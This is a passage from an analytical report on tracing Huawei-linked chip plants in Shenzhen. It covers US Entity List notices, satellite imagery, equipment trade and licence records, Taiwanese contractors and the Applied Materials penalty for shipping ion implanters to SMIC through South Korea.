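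Twelve days later Patel and colleagues published what they called an "incomplete corporate family tree" of Huawei's chip companies. They described the firms as controlled by Huawei, but the text around the diagram gives no shareholdings, so a reader can't tell a subsidiary from a company with a Huawei founder. The text does credit earlier work by Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and the House letter. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) cited both the October letter and the family-tree article. Treating these three as separate confirmations would count Bloomberg's reporting several times, although Patel and colleagues added their own material on the sites and equipment.

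### The reasons in the Federal Register

US listings are stronger evidence than a letter, since officials may have intelligence that nobody else has. Officials must also publish a reason, which is worth reading closely because the legal test covers companies that "pose a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in activities against US interests. They can therefore list a company for what it might do, without finding that it has done anything or that Huawei owns it.

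The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) added PXW to the list, effective 16 December 2022, citing a "risk of diversion to a party on the BIS Entity List". This means that PXW might pass American goods to a company that could not buy them itself. The notice doesn't name that company, although its next paragraph names Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision as possible recipients of goods from YMTC, a memory manufacturer. DIGITIMES reported that officials had listed PXW for its place in Huawei's supply chain, which is the natural reading of the notice but isn't stated in it.

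US officials were more direct two years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which took effect on 2 December, grouped ten companies together on the grounds that they "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to help China make its own advanced chips for military modernisation. The ten included SwaySure, Pengxinxu, Si'En, SiCarrier and the similarly named Xinkailai Industrial Machinery. Pengjin, which Patel and colleagues had described as part of the network five weeks earlier, was not among the 140 additions.

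The licence terms differed between companies. The controls on SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En also covered some foreign-made equipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls on PXW and Fujian Jinhua in the same way. Officials would presume refusal of all licence applications for Si'En, but for SwaySure and Pengxinxu they would review applications case by case for goods outside a set of sensitive equipment categories. Suppliers needed a licence to send SiCarrier anything under US jurisdiction, but the foreign-equipment extension did not apply to it.

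The Bureau did not call the ten companies Huawei subsidiaries or affiliates in this passage. It had used that language for 68 other companies in 2019, so the difference may be deliberate. The 2024 notice is good evidence that a committee of US agencies believed these firms could help Huawei, but it is only weak evidence that Huawei owns them, and it does not establish whether Huawei controls them. All three companies in the October letter were on the list within seven weeks, but the US government had reportedly been considering them well before the letter, so the lawmakers may have had little influence on the decision.

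### What Huawei denies

Huawei has denied any connection with SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to the Financial Times's 2025 report on Guanlan, which Asia Business Daily summarised in *Satellite Images Reveal Change in China... Huawei Moves Toward Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency*. The Financial Times reported that Huawei did not own the two companies' plants but was attracting investment for them behind the scenes and sharing staff and technology. Kharon asked MaxOne, Huawei and HiSilicon about a different set of ties, and none of them replied.

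The scope of Huawei's denial is unclear because its exact words are not preserved in the available source, a summary of a newspaper's paraphrase. The available records support a denial that Huawei owned either company, but a denial of any dealings with them would contradict the same newspaper's report that SwaySure supplies memory for Huawei's cars and consumer devices. Huawei also had a motive to deny ties, since open ones could have made the two firms' Japanese and Dutch suppliers more cautious. Washington had already listed both firms by then, but Japan and the Netherlands had not adopted the US list.

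The absence of Huawei shareholdings doesn't settle whether Huawei controls a plant. Huawei openly invests in suppliers through Hubble and could have done so here, but it would have avoided this if it wanted to hide a fab from US officials. A city that wanted its own chip industry would also have used its own money and hired people from its biggest technology company. CSIS points to a third possibility, that Huawei could direct plants it didn't own because the state wanted it to, without a shareholder chain or a hidden contract. In March 2023 the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two toolmakers at the centre of a national chip programme, with Huawei effectively in the lead.

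A management contract with Huawei would be strong evidence that Huawei directs a plant. The public evidence on the three best-known Shenzhen firms is as follows.

| Tie to Huawei | PXW | SiCarrier | SwaySure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | None in the 2021 record; the city's group owned it all | None reported; the city's group founded it | None in the 2022 record; a Shenzhen state fund owned it all |
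| Money | City ownership documented; support from Huawei alleged | City founding documented; help from Huawei in finding investors reported | City ownership documented; help from Huawei in finding investors reported |
| Staff | Founder came from Huawei | Reported spin-out from a Huawei laboratory | Former Huawei executives alleged; the known leaders came from TSMC and Elpida |
| Supply | Huawei's use of the plant reported; exclusivity not shown | City plan placed it in a supply chain with HiSilicon | Memory for Huawei products reported; exclusivity not shown |
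| Direction | Claimed by unnamed sources | Inferred from the other ties | Inferred from the other ties |

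## Locating plants and dating their construction from satellite images

Satellite images can confirm that a plant stands at a particular place and show when it was built, but neither they nor company records establish who controls the Shenzhen plants. Two published investigations used images in this way. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues showed three pairs of neighbouring fabs, and in May 2025 the Financial Times showed three new factories in Guanlan, on the edge of Shenzhen. Their claims about Huawei rest mostly on other evidence.

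### From an address to a construction date

An investigator usually starts with a company's name and needs to find its plot of land. The registered address may be only an office. The US Entity List also gives addresses, which the Bureau of Industry and Security revises as it learns more. In December 2024 it changed the addresses for Fujian Jinhua and SMIC's South China subsidiary.

Chinese planning records tend to be more precise. Local governments publish the results of industrial land sales, usually with the plot's location and area, the buyer's name and the agreed date for starting work. A fab uses toxic gases and strong acids, so it needs an environmental assessment, and the published version normally describes the plot and its surroundings. State-funded builders have to invite bids for large construction contracts, and the invitation gives the site, the floor area and often the schedule.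 Most of these documents are published before the foundations are laid, so an investigator who finds them early can follow the site from the start. A common mistake is to assume that the buyer will run the plant, since a city developer may buy the land and lease the finished factory to another company.

After locating the plot, the investigator orders archived satellite images of it. Image providers differ in how detailed their images are and how often they photograph a site.

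| Service | Detail | Coverage | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanetScope (Planet Labs) | About 3 m per pixel | Nearly every day | Dating the stages of construction |
| SkySat (Planet Labs) | About 0.5 m per pixel | To order, sometimes more than once a day | Bridges, tanks and vehicles |
| Sentinel-2 (European Union) | 10 m per pixel | About every five days | A free check that a site has changed |
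| SkyWatch | Depends on the satellite | Depends on the satellite | Buying images from several operators |

Planet Labs supplied the Guanlan images, but the published credit doesn't show whether they came from its PlanetScope or SkySat satellites. Patel and colleagues credit SkyWatch, which resells images from other companies' satellites, so the resolution can't be determined from the credit.

Image resolution limits what an investigator can claim. At 3 metres per pixel, a factory 200 metres long spans about 67 pixels, enough to follow its construction. A covered bridge 4 metres wide would fill only one or two pixels and could be mistaken for a shadow, but at half a metre per pixel it would be eight pixels wide.

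PlanetScope satellites routinely photograph almost all land, so someone who learns of a site in 2025 can look at images of it from 2022. The SkySat archive has more gaps because those satellites mostly photograph what customers order. Clouds also spoil many images, especially during Shenzhen's long rainy season. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but these are harder to interpret.

Each stage of construction began between the last clear image without it and the first clear image with it. If the ground is untouched on 3 March and excavators are at work on 24 March, digging began within those three weeks. Two images taken almost three years apart only place the start within that period, unless one of them shows the work under way.

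Investigators usually look for three stages:

- **Ground-breaking.** Vegetation gives way to bare soil and then to foundations. The foundations are the safer marker, since a city may level a plot before it has a buyer.
- **Roof closure.** Until the roof goes on, an image can show the frame and the floor plan. Afterwards the interior is out of sight for good.
- **Utility buildings.** An electrical substation, gas tanks, a water-treatment plant and rows of cooling towers help to distinguish a fab from a warehouse. They don't identify the process node, because a 28 nm fab and a 7 nm fab need much the same services.

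A complete set of utility buildings suggests that the owner expects to install machines soon, but it is a poor predictor of production. SMIC postponed mass production at its Jingcheng fab near Beijing after pilot production had begun, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause*. Someone who saw only the finished building would probably have expected a full production line. SMIC is publicly traded and reports on its plans, whereas the private Shenzhen firms are under no such pressure to announce a delay.

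The last step is to visit the site. Chinese building sites normally display a board that lists the client, the designer, the main contractor and the planned dates. A photograph of the board can confirm that the investigator has matched the company to the correct plot. But the board names the legal client, so finding out who is behind that company still depends on the company register, which has gaps.

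### Three factories in Guanlan

The Financial Times reported that Huawei was the key player behind three manufacturing sites in Guanlan, and that one of them would be its first attempt to make its own high-end chips. The newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter and its own visits near the sites as evidence of Huawei's role, according to the opening of the article as reproduced in OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. It said nobody had previously reported the details of the three facilities.

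The newspaper compared Planet Labs satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. The images showed how quickly the three factories had gone up since work started in 2022. The newspaper also noted that the factories shared a distinctive architectural style.

People with knowledge of the sites said Huawei operated one of the three and would use it to make 7 nm phone chips and its Ascend AI processors. The newspaper attributed the other two to SiCarrier, the toolmaker that the city founded, and SwaySure, the city-owned memory company. Other chip plants nearby belonged to PXW and Pensun, according to heise online.

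| Claim about Guanlan | Evidence | Could an image show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three large factories stand there | Images and visits | Yes |
| Construction began in 2022 | Images | Yes, with enough of them |
| The factories look alike | Images and visits | Yes |
| Huawei is behind all three | People, supported by visits | No |
| Huawei operates one of them | People | No |
| That plant will make 7 nm chips | People | No |
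| Full operation is at least a year away | Not clear from the retellings | Only that the building is unfinished |

The location is the easiest part for outsiders to verify. Mapcreator's *Huawei Expands Footprint in Shenzhen Amid Advanced Chip Production Developments* describes the newspaper's map of Shenzhen, which marks Huawei's new sites with red squares. The map's scale bar represents 5 km, so the squares are too coarse to give an address, but they narrow the search to a neighbourhood where free satellite images would show buildings of this size.

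The start date is fairly well supported too, though the two published images may not be enough to prove it. If the 2022 image showed an empty plot, construction could have started at any time between then and April 2025. TrendForce describes the images as covering the past three years, which suggests the newspaper had more than the two that most outlets mention.

The retellings disagree about which factories the images show. A caption in heise online's article describes three new chip plants, TrendForce says the images cover the SwaySure and SiCarrier plants, and Xataka's caption describes a plant belonging to Huawei and SwaySure. The disagreement casts little doubt on whether the buildings exist. But nothing visible on a roof distinguishes a SiCarrier building from a Huawei one, so the names in every caption depend on what someone told the newspaper.

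News reports disagree about whether Huawei's plant was running. Heise online says it had already gone into operation. TrendForce reports that construction was nearly complete but that full operation was at least a year away, because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese machines. Asia Business Daily gives the same delay and says the facilities were still being tested. The original article opens by describing a line that Huawei "is building", so heise online probably overstated the progress. A satellite image from April 2025 couldn't have settled this, because a fab being tested looks the same from above as one in production.

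The shared style is the only visible clue that might show who controls the sites. Three unrelated companies would be unlikely to choose the same unusual design independently, so the style is decent evidence that somebody planned the sites together. It is weak evidence that Huawei did, because the city had backed at least two of the three, and a city agency could have hired one architect for all of them.

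The case for Huawei's role therefore depends on the newspaper's human sources. There were several, and a newspaper with a reputation to protect judged them credible, so their accounts carry some weight. But outsiders can't tell whether they knew of Huawei's role first-hand or had all heard of it from the same place. During their visits, the reporters may have seen signs or badges or talked with workers, but the retellings don't include those details. Huawei's denial of any connection with SiCarrier and SwaySure is evidence against its involvement.

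The two investigations also overlap slightly, because the Financial Times quoted Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, on Huawei's attempt to build every part of the AI supply chain. His comment was about Huawei's ambitions, so it doesn't make the Guanlan evidence circular. But it isn't independent confirmation of the October 2024 article, because both come from the same analyst.

### SMIC's wafer bridge and two sets of neighbours

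Patel and colleagues used images to argue that export rules barred some plants from buying advanced machines but let neighboring plants buy them freely. Their examples were two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, the start-up Pengjin across the street from PXW, and a new Pensun fab next to a SMIC site in Shenzhen.

Inside a large fab, wafers travel in sealed boxes that hang from rails near the ceiling. A wafer bridge is an enclosed corridor that extends those rails to another building. According to Patel and colleagues, the listed SMIC building worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The unlisted one officially ran only older processes and could import equipment suitable for both older and advanced ones.

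A satellite image can show that a corridor exists but not what runs inside it, since corridors that carry staff, pipes or cables look similar. Patel and colleagues state that this one holds an automated track, but they don't say in the text how they know, or identify the two buildings. They could have learned this from a construction drawing, a supplier's contract or a former employee. Because the image can't confirm the track, the claim still rests on a single source, although politicians and other outlets have repeated it.

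These layouts mattered because the export rules applied to individual companies and buildings. An unlisted plant that declared an older node could therefore buy most of the machines that its neighbour was barred from buying. If the neighbour could then use those machines, the restrictions on it would be much less effective.

Five weeks after the article, the US government partly closed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) introduced eight new red flags, which are warning signs that a supplier must resolve before shipping. One applies when a customer's building is physically connected to a building that makes advanced chips. The two count as a single facility unless the supplier obtains an advisory opinion from the Bureau that resolves the matter, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability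 to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). A connecting bridge visible in a good satellite image can therefore now affect what a toolmaker may sell.

The red flag doesn't extend to a building across the street. The three pairs therefore fared quite differently.

| Pair | Link shown | Status in October 2024 | After the December 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SMIC fabs | Covered bridge | One listed, one not | Count as one facility unless the Bureau clears them |
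| PXW and Pengjin | Opposite sides of a street | PXW listed, Pengjin not | Pengjin was not among the additions |
| SMIC and Pensun | Adjacent sites | SMIC listed, Pensun not | Pensun apparently listed as Pengxinxu |

DIGITIMES reports that Pensun used to go by the abbreviation PXX, which fits the name Pengxinxu in the notice. The reason officials published for the listing concerned Huawei and didn't mention SMIC's site next door, so the listing doesn't show that they thought Pensun was helping SMIC.

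The article may not have caused the new red flag either. Five weeks is a short time to draft and clear a federal rule, and officials may have already known about the bridge. But the article did give Congress a concrete example. John Moolenaar, who had co-signed the October letter on Huawei's chip network, cited a report of the wafer bridge in a letter about the new rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*. He welcomed the additions to the Entity List but complained about the remaining loopholes. The outlet considered the main loophole to be that Washington still restricted individual fabs instead of whole companies.

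### Does a neighbour share its machines?

Patel and colleagues argue mostly from motive and opportunity. They ask whether readers really believe that nothing crosses the bridge, and say that regulators "yet again" have to believe the same about Pengjin and PXW. They don't describe a specific machine that was moved, or a wafer that was started at one plant and finished at the one next door.

They also point out that a buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any fab, restricted or not, which they call even easier than using a neighbouring plant. If so, a company that wants to divert machines doesn't need a friendly plant next door, and plants far apart deserve about as much suspicion as plants on the same street.

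Chip plants are also often neighbours for innocent reasons. They need clean water, reliable electricity and specialist gas suppliers, and cities like to put them together in industrial parks. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a one-in-four chance that two plants share production, and that 60 percent of pairs that share production are neighbours, compared with 40 percent of pairs that don't. Learning that the two plants are neighbours then raises the chance only to one in three. These numbers are invented, but the real percentages would have to differ far more for an address to be strong evidence. Nobody has published a count of how many Chinese fabs have another fab next door.

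A working wafer bridge is much stronger evidence because it costs money, takes up cleanroom space and has little purpose unless wafers cross it. If 30 percent of sharing pairs had one and only 2 percent of the others did, finding a bridge would raise the same one-in-four chance to five in six. Even then, the older fab's machines might not have worked on 7 nm chips, since SMIC could be moving ordinary 28 nm wafers to whichever building had spare capacity.

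The bridge also makes it less useful to check where machines are installed. SMIC can carry wafers across it to machines in the unrestricted fab instead of moving those machines into the restricted building. An inspector who checked every serial number in the unrestricted fab against the export papers would therefore find each machine where it should be.

The Pengjin case depends on the wafer size its equipment handles, which the image doesn't show. Pengjin makes gallium nitride chips, and most gallium nitride factories use wafers 150 or 200 mm across. Advanced logic lines use 300 mm wafers, and a production machine built for one size generally can't handle the other without major changes. If Pengjin bought ordinary gallium nitride equipment, most of it would be of little use to PXW. If it ordered 300 mm machines suited to advanced logic, that would be far more suspicious than its address.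 Patel and colleagues stress what Pengjin was free to buy, which doesn't establish what it bought.

The case of Pensun and SMIC looks weaker still, since SMIC's most advanced fabs are mainly in Shanghai and this site is in Shenzhen. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave some companies an additional marking, Footnote 5, for involvement in advanced chips or a risk of it. Pensun (Pengxinxu) received the marking, as did SMIC's parent company and its Beijing and South China units, but SMIC's Shenzhen subsidiary did not. This suggests that officials worried more about the newcomer than about the established fab beside it, roughly the reverse of the pattern the article describes.

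The same notice gives the best official support for sharing within SMIC. It lists SMIC's research company in Shanghai and a technology centre in Beijing because they had acquired, or tried to acquire, American tools or components that "risk supporting" advanced production at listed companies' plants. That is close to what Patel and colleagues allege about the bridge. But the notice doesn't mention a bridge or a particular machine, and it describes a risk without finding that diversion took place.

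Access to the plants would help more than further images. In November 2024 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed suspending SMIC's existing export licences unless China allowed a thorough audit of the company's facilities and records, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Congressman accuses SMIC of making 7nm chips for China*. Fab software normally logs which machine processed which batch of wafers and when. An auditor who could trust those logs could tell whether a 7 nm batch had used the older fab's equipment.

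Some advocates of tighter controls don't think anyone should have to prove sharing. Patel and colleagues would treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that rules aimed at named companies can't keep up with China's rapid construction and complex corporate structures, and that only country-wide limits on advanced equipment would work reliably. This position is coherent, and a layout that makes diversion easy supports it. A licensing officer may need to know only that sharing can't be ruled out, but a report that says sharing took place needs evidence that it did.

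### What "trivial time" measures

Patel and colleagues wrote that "if we can find this with some satellite photos in trivial time," the rules must be easy to get around. They wanted the government to update the Entity List every month and add geographic checks.

The remark is believable for the work they did. Earlier reporting, which they credit, had already named some of the companies. A named fab usually has a known address, and checking the plots around it could easily take only minutes. But the remark leaves out the months or years that reporters had spent getting the names, and any searches that found nothing.

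An analyst who knows the addresses of 50 fabs and examines everything within 1 km of each would search about 157 square kilometres, which is less than a tenth of Shenzhen and roughly one 60,000th of China. An analyst with no list of names would have to start with the whole country and then work out which of its many large industrial buildings were fabs. The time it took to find Pengjin is a poor guide to how long that would take.

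The geographic check still makes sense as a proposal for export controls. Whenever officials add a fab to the Entity List, somebody could spend an hour looking at the surrounding plots and asking who owns them. This would have turned up Pengjin's building, but not a partner plant in another city or a machine stored in a warehouse.

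## Following the equipment and the contractors

A fab that needs foreign machines leaves records outside China, where its backers can't easily remove them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on five toolmakers' sales to China, estimates that the five hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. They are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to the report, making a chip takes more than a hundred pieces of equipment, and ASML's machines sold for an average of about $42 million each in 2024. For each machine, somebody takes an order, completes customs papers, sends engineers to install it and supplies spare parts for years. Outsiders can read only some of these records, and those rarely name the fab.

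### Where a machine leaves traces

Toolmakers publish their sales by country. China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). These totals combine purchases by Huawei-linked fabs with those by SMIC and foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. American companies must disclose when one customer provides at least 10 percent of their revenue, but several separately registered fabs could each stay well below that threshold.

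Chinese customs data are more detailed. The customs agency publishes monthly imports under eight-digit product codes, with the country of origin and the importer's home province. The international heading 8486 covers chipmaking machines, and China's longer codes separate lithography machines from etching and deposition equipment. A researcher studying Shenzhen could check imports of Dutch lithography machines by companies in Guangdong, the surrounding province, for a jump that the province's known fabs don't explain. The average price per machine suggests the type. Machines averaging $70 million are probably immersion systems, and those averaging $15 million are probably older dry ones.

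The method has limits. If a trading company in Beijing imports a machine for a fab in Shenzhen, the figures will show it under Beijing. Guangdong also has several fabs that nobody ties to Huawei, including SMIC's in Shenzhen. Fabs use the same machines for old and new nodes, so a product code can't show what a fab will make with them.

Exporting countries' trade data give a second count. If the Netherlands reports 20 lithography machines sent to China in a quarter and China reports 12 received, the other eight may still be in transit or may have gone through another country. Values never match exactly, since Chinese import figures normally include freight and insurance. An investigator also has to look at where a company builds its machines. Lam has a factory in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, so some of their sales to China never appear in American export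 figures.

Export licence applications are much more specific because they name the buyer and the goods. Governments keep them confidential, but the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained some figures. One toolmaker applied for 196 US licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. Officials approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. Another toolmaker won approval for 39 of 66. An approved licence doesn't prove that the shipment took place.

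The committee also saw ASML's 2023 and 2024 applications for licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. None had been approved when the committee saw them, but they are good evidence that the two fabs had ASML machines or expected to get them, since a toolmaker has little reason to seek a licence for a customer that neither has its machines nor expects any.

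After installation, a machine still needs spare parts, software and visits from engineers. Patel and colleagues say that all advanced fab equipment also reports some detailed information to support staff at the manufacturer and in local offices. They also say that Chinese national security laws prohibit American companies from sharing this data with foreign parties, so they doubt that Washington gets much from it now. They don't say whether the data include a machine's location. The House committee wants the government to require location tracking, which suggests that toolmakers can't currently be sure of knowing where every machine is.

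| Record | Names the fab? | Public? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers' sales by country | Rarely | Yes | Mixes all customers in China |
| Chinese customs data | No | Yes | Gives the importer's province, which may not be the fab's |
| Exporters' trade data | No | Yes | Misses machines built in a third country |
| Export licences | Yes | No | Shows permission, not delivery |
| Service contracts | Yes | Rarely | Local or unauthorised engineers may do the work |
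| Data from installed machines | Usually | No | The fab may disconnect the machine |

### The $7.3 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the Huawei network's purchases comes from one source, Patel and colleagues. In October 2024 they estimated that its fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign wafer fabrication equipment that year, 27 percent more than in 2023. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. Adding SMIC and CXMT, which they describe as working closely with Huawei, would put the group second, behind TSMC. They said more than half of the equipment came from American companies.

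The listed sources are "Company Reports, SemiAnalysis", and the text doesn't explain the calculation. It probably started with the toolmakers' reported sales to China, subtracted estimated purchases by other customers, and used information from industry contacts to divide up the rest. SMIC publishes its capital spending, which would help with the subtraction, but PXW and SwaySure are private and publish nothing comparable.

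If that is how they did it, small errors elsewhere would matter a great deal. The five toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in their 2024 financial years, according to the House committee. Subtracting the network's $7.3 billion leaves about $31 billion from other customers. A 5 percent error in that figure would be about $1.5 billion, as large as the network's estimated increase over 2023. The total also depends on which companies count as Huawei's, and SemiAnalysis's family tree includes firms whose ties to Huawei remain unproven.

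The article also claims that the network's spending was "effectively zero in 2022", which is hard to square with this growth rate. A 27 percent rise to $7.3 billion means that the network spent about $5.7 billion in 2023, so nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2022 came in that year. This is possible, since PXW was expecting its first machines in 2023 and Chinese fabs were buying early in case the rules tightened. But the figures imply a huge jump followed by fairly modest growth, whereas the article seems to suggest a steady two-year climb.

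### What the toolmakers' sales data show

All five toolmakers gave the House Select Committee on the CCP information on their sales, which SemiAnalysis did not have. SwaySure, Pensun and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five companies between 2022 and 2024. PXW, which Washington had listed in December 2022, was a top customer of two. This is the strongest public evidence that these plants bought a lot of foreign equipment, because it comes from the companies that sold the equipment. The evidence on Huawei's role is weaker, because the committee relies partly on an October 2024 letter from its own leaders.

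The committee didn't publish a total for any individual fab, but its figures allow a rough check on the $7.3 billion. In 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold about $4.2 billion of equipment, or 9 percent of their revenue, to companies already on a US restricted list. Another 10 percent of their revenue came from companies that were added to a list later, by February 2025, which works out at roughly $4.7 billion. The same calculation for Lam's sales to these later-listed companies gives about $3.3 billion. The three toolmakers therefore sold roughly $8 billion of equipment to companies that were not yet restricted, including SwaySure, Pensun and SiEn.

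That is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate but doesn't confirm it. The $8 billion omits Applied Materials and KLA, so the full amount must be larger. But it includes sales to CXMT, a very big buyer that the Pentagon added to a list in January 2025 and that isn't included in the $7.3 billion. Lam's figures do support a surge in 2023. Its sales to companies that Washington later restricted rose from about $0.4 billion in its 2023 financial year to $3.3 billion in the next, which began in July 2023.

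The committee thinks Lam may have replaced Chinese customers that Washington had listed with newer "substitute entities" that did the same job and weren't yet listed. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. These figures are consistent with substitution, but also with CXMT simply having expanded. The committee didn't publish the customer-by-customer figures that would settle the question.

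The US restrictions affected the three US toolmakers, whose sales to companies already on a list fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron didn't need US licences for most of their exports, and their sales to such companies more than tripled. An investigator with only American records would therefore have seen a shrinking share of the trade.

In these figures, "restricted" covers companies on any of three US lists and their known affiliates. One of the lists limits investment rather than exports. The committee says it didn't look for illegal conduct and doesn't accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. It presents the figures as an argument for country-wide limits on sales to China.

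### The Taiwanese contractors in Shenzhen

Investigators can identify a fab through its builders and suppliers of plant systems before its machines arrive. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that four Taiwanese companies were helping to build plants in Shenzhen for firms it linked to Huawei. Its reporters had visited a nearly finished site in late August. Workers there wore safety vests with their employers' names and logos, according to the opening of the article as reproduced by OODA Loop. At a second site, Bloomberg identified workers from another Taiwanese company's subsidiary. The fourth company, Cica-Huntek, had announced its contracts with PXW and Pensun on its website.

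A March 2025 report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, reproduces Bloomberg's table of suppliers and summarises the companies' replies. Besides the Taiwanese firms, Bloomberg listed the French company Air Liquide as a supplier to PXW.

| Company | Plants named by Bloomberg | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Topco Scientific | PXW | Its Suzhou unit won a wastewater contract in early 2022, before the US listed PXW |
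| L&K Engineering | PXW, Pensun | Its Chinese subsidiary does only interior, electrical and pipe work |
| United Integrated Services | SwaySure | A subsidiary renovated the interior and never signed a contract with Huawei |
| Cica-Huntek | PXW, Pensun | It has supplied chemical delivery systems since June 2022, but no chipmaking machines |

The replies are better evidence than most denials because three of the four companies confirmed work at a named plant. They also help date the construction, showing that PXW's builders were arranging wastewater treatment in early 2022 and chemical supply from that June, about a year and a half before Bloomberg's story. Outsiders could have learned some of this sooner, since all four companies trade on Taiwan's stock markets and Cica-Huntek was advertising its customers.

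The investigation confirmed that the plants existed and showed who was building them, but a vest or a building contract need not mention Huawei even if Huawei was behind the plant. For the link to Huawei, Bloomberg cited the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to the Taipei Times (2023), so that claim still came largely from the association's warning.

Taiwan's government reacted within days. The economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said that to her knowledge the companies hadn't supplied key technology or equipment. CNN's *Taiwan investigates firms that worked with Chinese companies reportedly supplying Huawei* reported that the ministry then opened an "administrative probe" into whether their work in China matched the investments it had approved. The ministry would also check for breaches of US sanctions. Each company could be fined up to 25 million New Taiwan dollars ($777,000), far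 less than a fab costs. South China Morning Post's *Taiwan probe suppliers helping Huawei build chip plants under radar* mentions a request for preliminary findings within a month.

The Control Yuan's report doesn't settle whether the companies broke any rules. The published version withholds the second of three findings, which the Control Yuan sent to the economy ministry with a request for improvements, and gives no outcome for the ministry's probe. A footnote adds that J.W. Kuo, Topco's chairman at the time of the story, became economy minister in May 2024. This put the ministry in an awkward position, but it isn't evidence that he interfered.

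Two months after Bloomberg's story, Taiwan published its first list of core technologies, with tougher penalties for anyone who steals related trade secrets. The list includes manufacturing at 14 nm and below, along with its key gases, chemicals and equipment. It probably doesn't cover wastewater plants or ordinary cleanrooms.

### Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea

The best-documented equipment case concerns SMIC, whose plants were never secret. On 11 February 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for illegal exports to SMIC. The announcement describes this as the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed (BIS 2026). The company admits the conduct in BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), which gives the details.

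The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials built their main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC until September 2020. In spring 2020, its trade staff began planning a "dual-build" process in case the US government restricted sales to SMIC. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules and send them to South Korea with the remaining parts. A subsidiary there would finish and test most of them, then ship them to China.

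On 25 September 2020 the Bureau told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to sell such equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager wrote that the company had to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. The Bureau added SMIC to the Entity List that December, and the first dual-build shipment left in March 2021. Applied Materials had licence applications pending throughout, but feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors in the meantime.

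The company's trade staff believed that enough work in Korea made the machines Korean. They applied the "substantial transformation" test, which comes from customs law and isn't in the export rules. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block when an order passed their checklist. The Bureau concluded that the equipment was American all along, because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there.

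The order lists 56 violations involving $126,250,150 of equipment. Fifty-four were completed shipments, worth about $118.5 million, between March 2021 and June 2022, and two were attempts, in November 2020 and July 2022. The fine of $252,500,300 is twice the value of the goods, which is the legal maximum, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce. Applied Materials said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without taking action.

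Trade statistics alone would have been a poor way to detect this. The modules went from the United States to Korea and then to China, while the enclosures and the units that load wafers came from Singapore. Data on direct American exports to China would have omitted these shipments, and Korean export data would have shown ordinary chipmaking equipment without a buyer's name. Applied Materials knew the customer for every machine because it started each one after SMIC placed an order. The government needed the company's internal records, and even then almost five years passed between the first completed shipment and the penalty.

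People often use the case to argue that China diverts advanced equipment, but it supports only the narrower claim that an American company misread the rules and sent American machines to a customer it knew was on the list. No false buyer was involved. The implanters went to six SMIC units in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen, and the order doesn't establish which nodes they served.

### How buyers get around the records

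Each evasion that Patel and colleagues describe affects a different record. When an unlisted neighbour buys the equipment, the paperwork shows the right street but the wrong user. When equipment is delivered to a warehouse, the recorded address may be out of date within weeks. When a toolmaker sells from a factory in a third country, the buyer and address are still recorded correctly, but the sale does not appear in American statistics and, at the time, could also fall outside American export controls.

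Their example of such a sale is a chamber that Lam makes for a type of etching used to make the newest transistors. Lam couldn't export it from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab. But it could legally sell the same chamber from its Malaysian factory, even to a company on the Entity List, as long as no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. Unlike the Korean machines, these chambers counted as foreign-made under the rules then in force.

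The US has since narrowed that route. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the December 2024 rules extended US control to many tools made in countries such as Malaysia, South Korea and Israel. The rules exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

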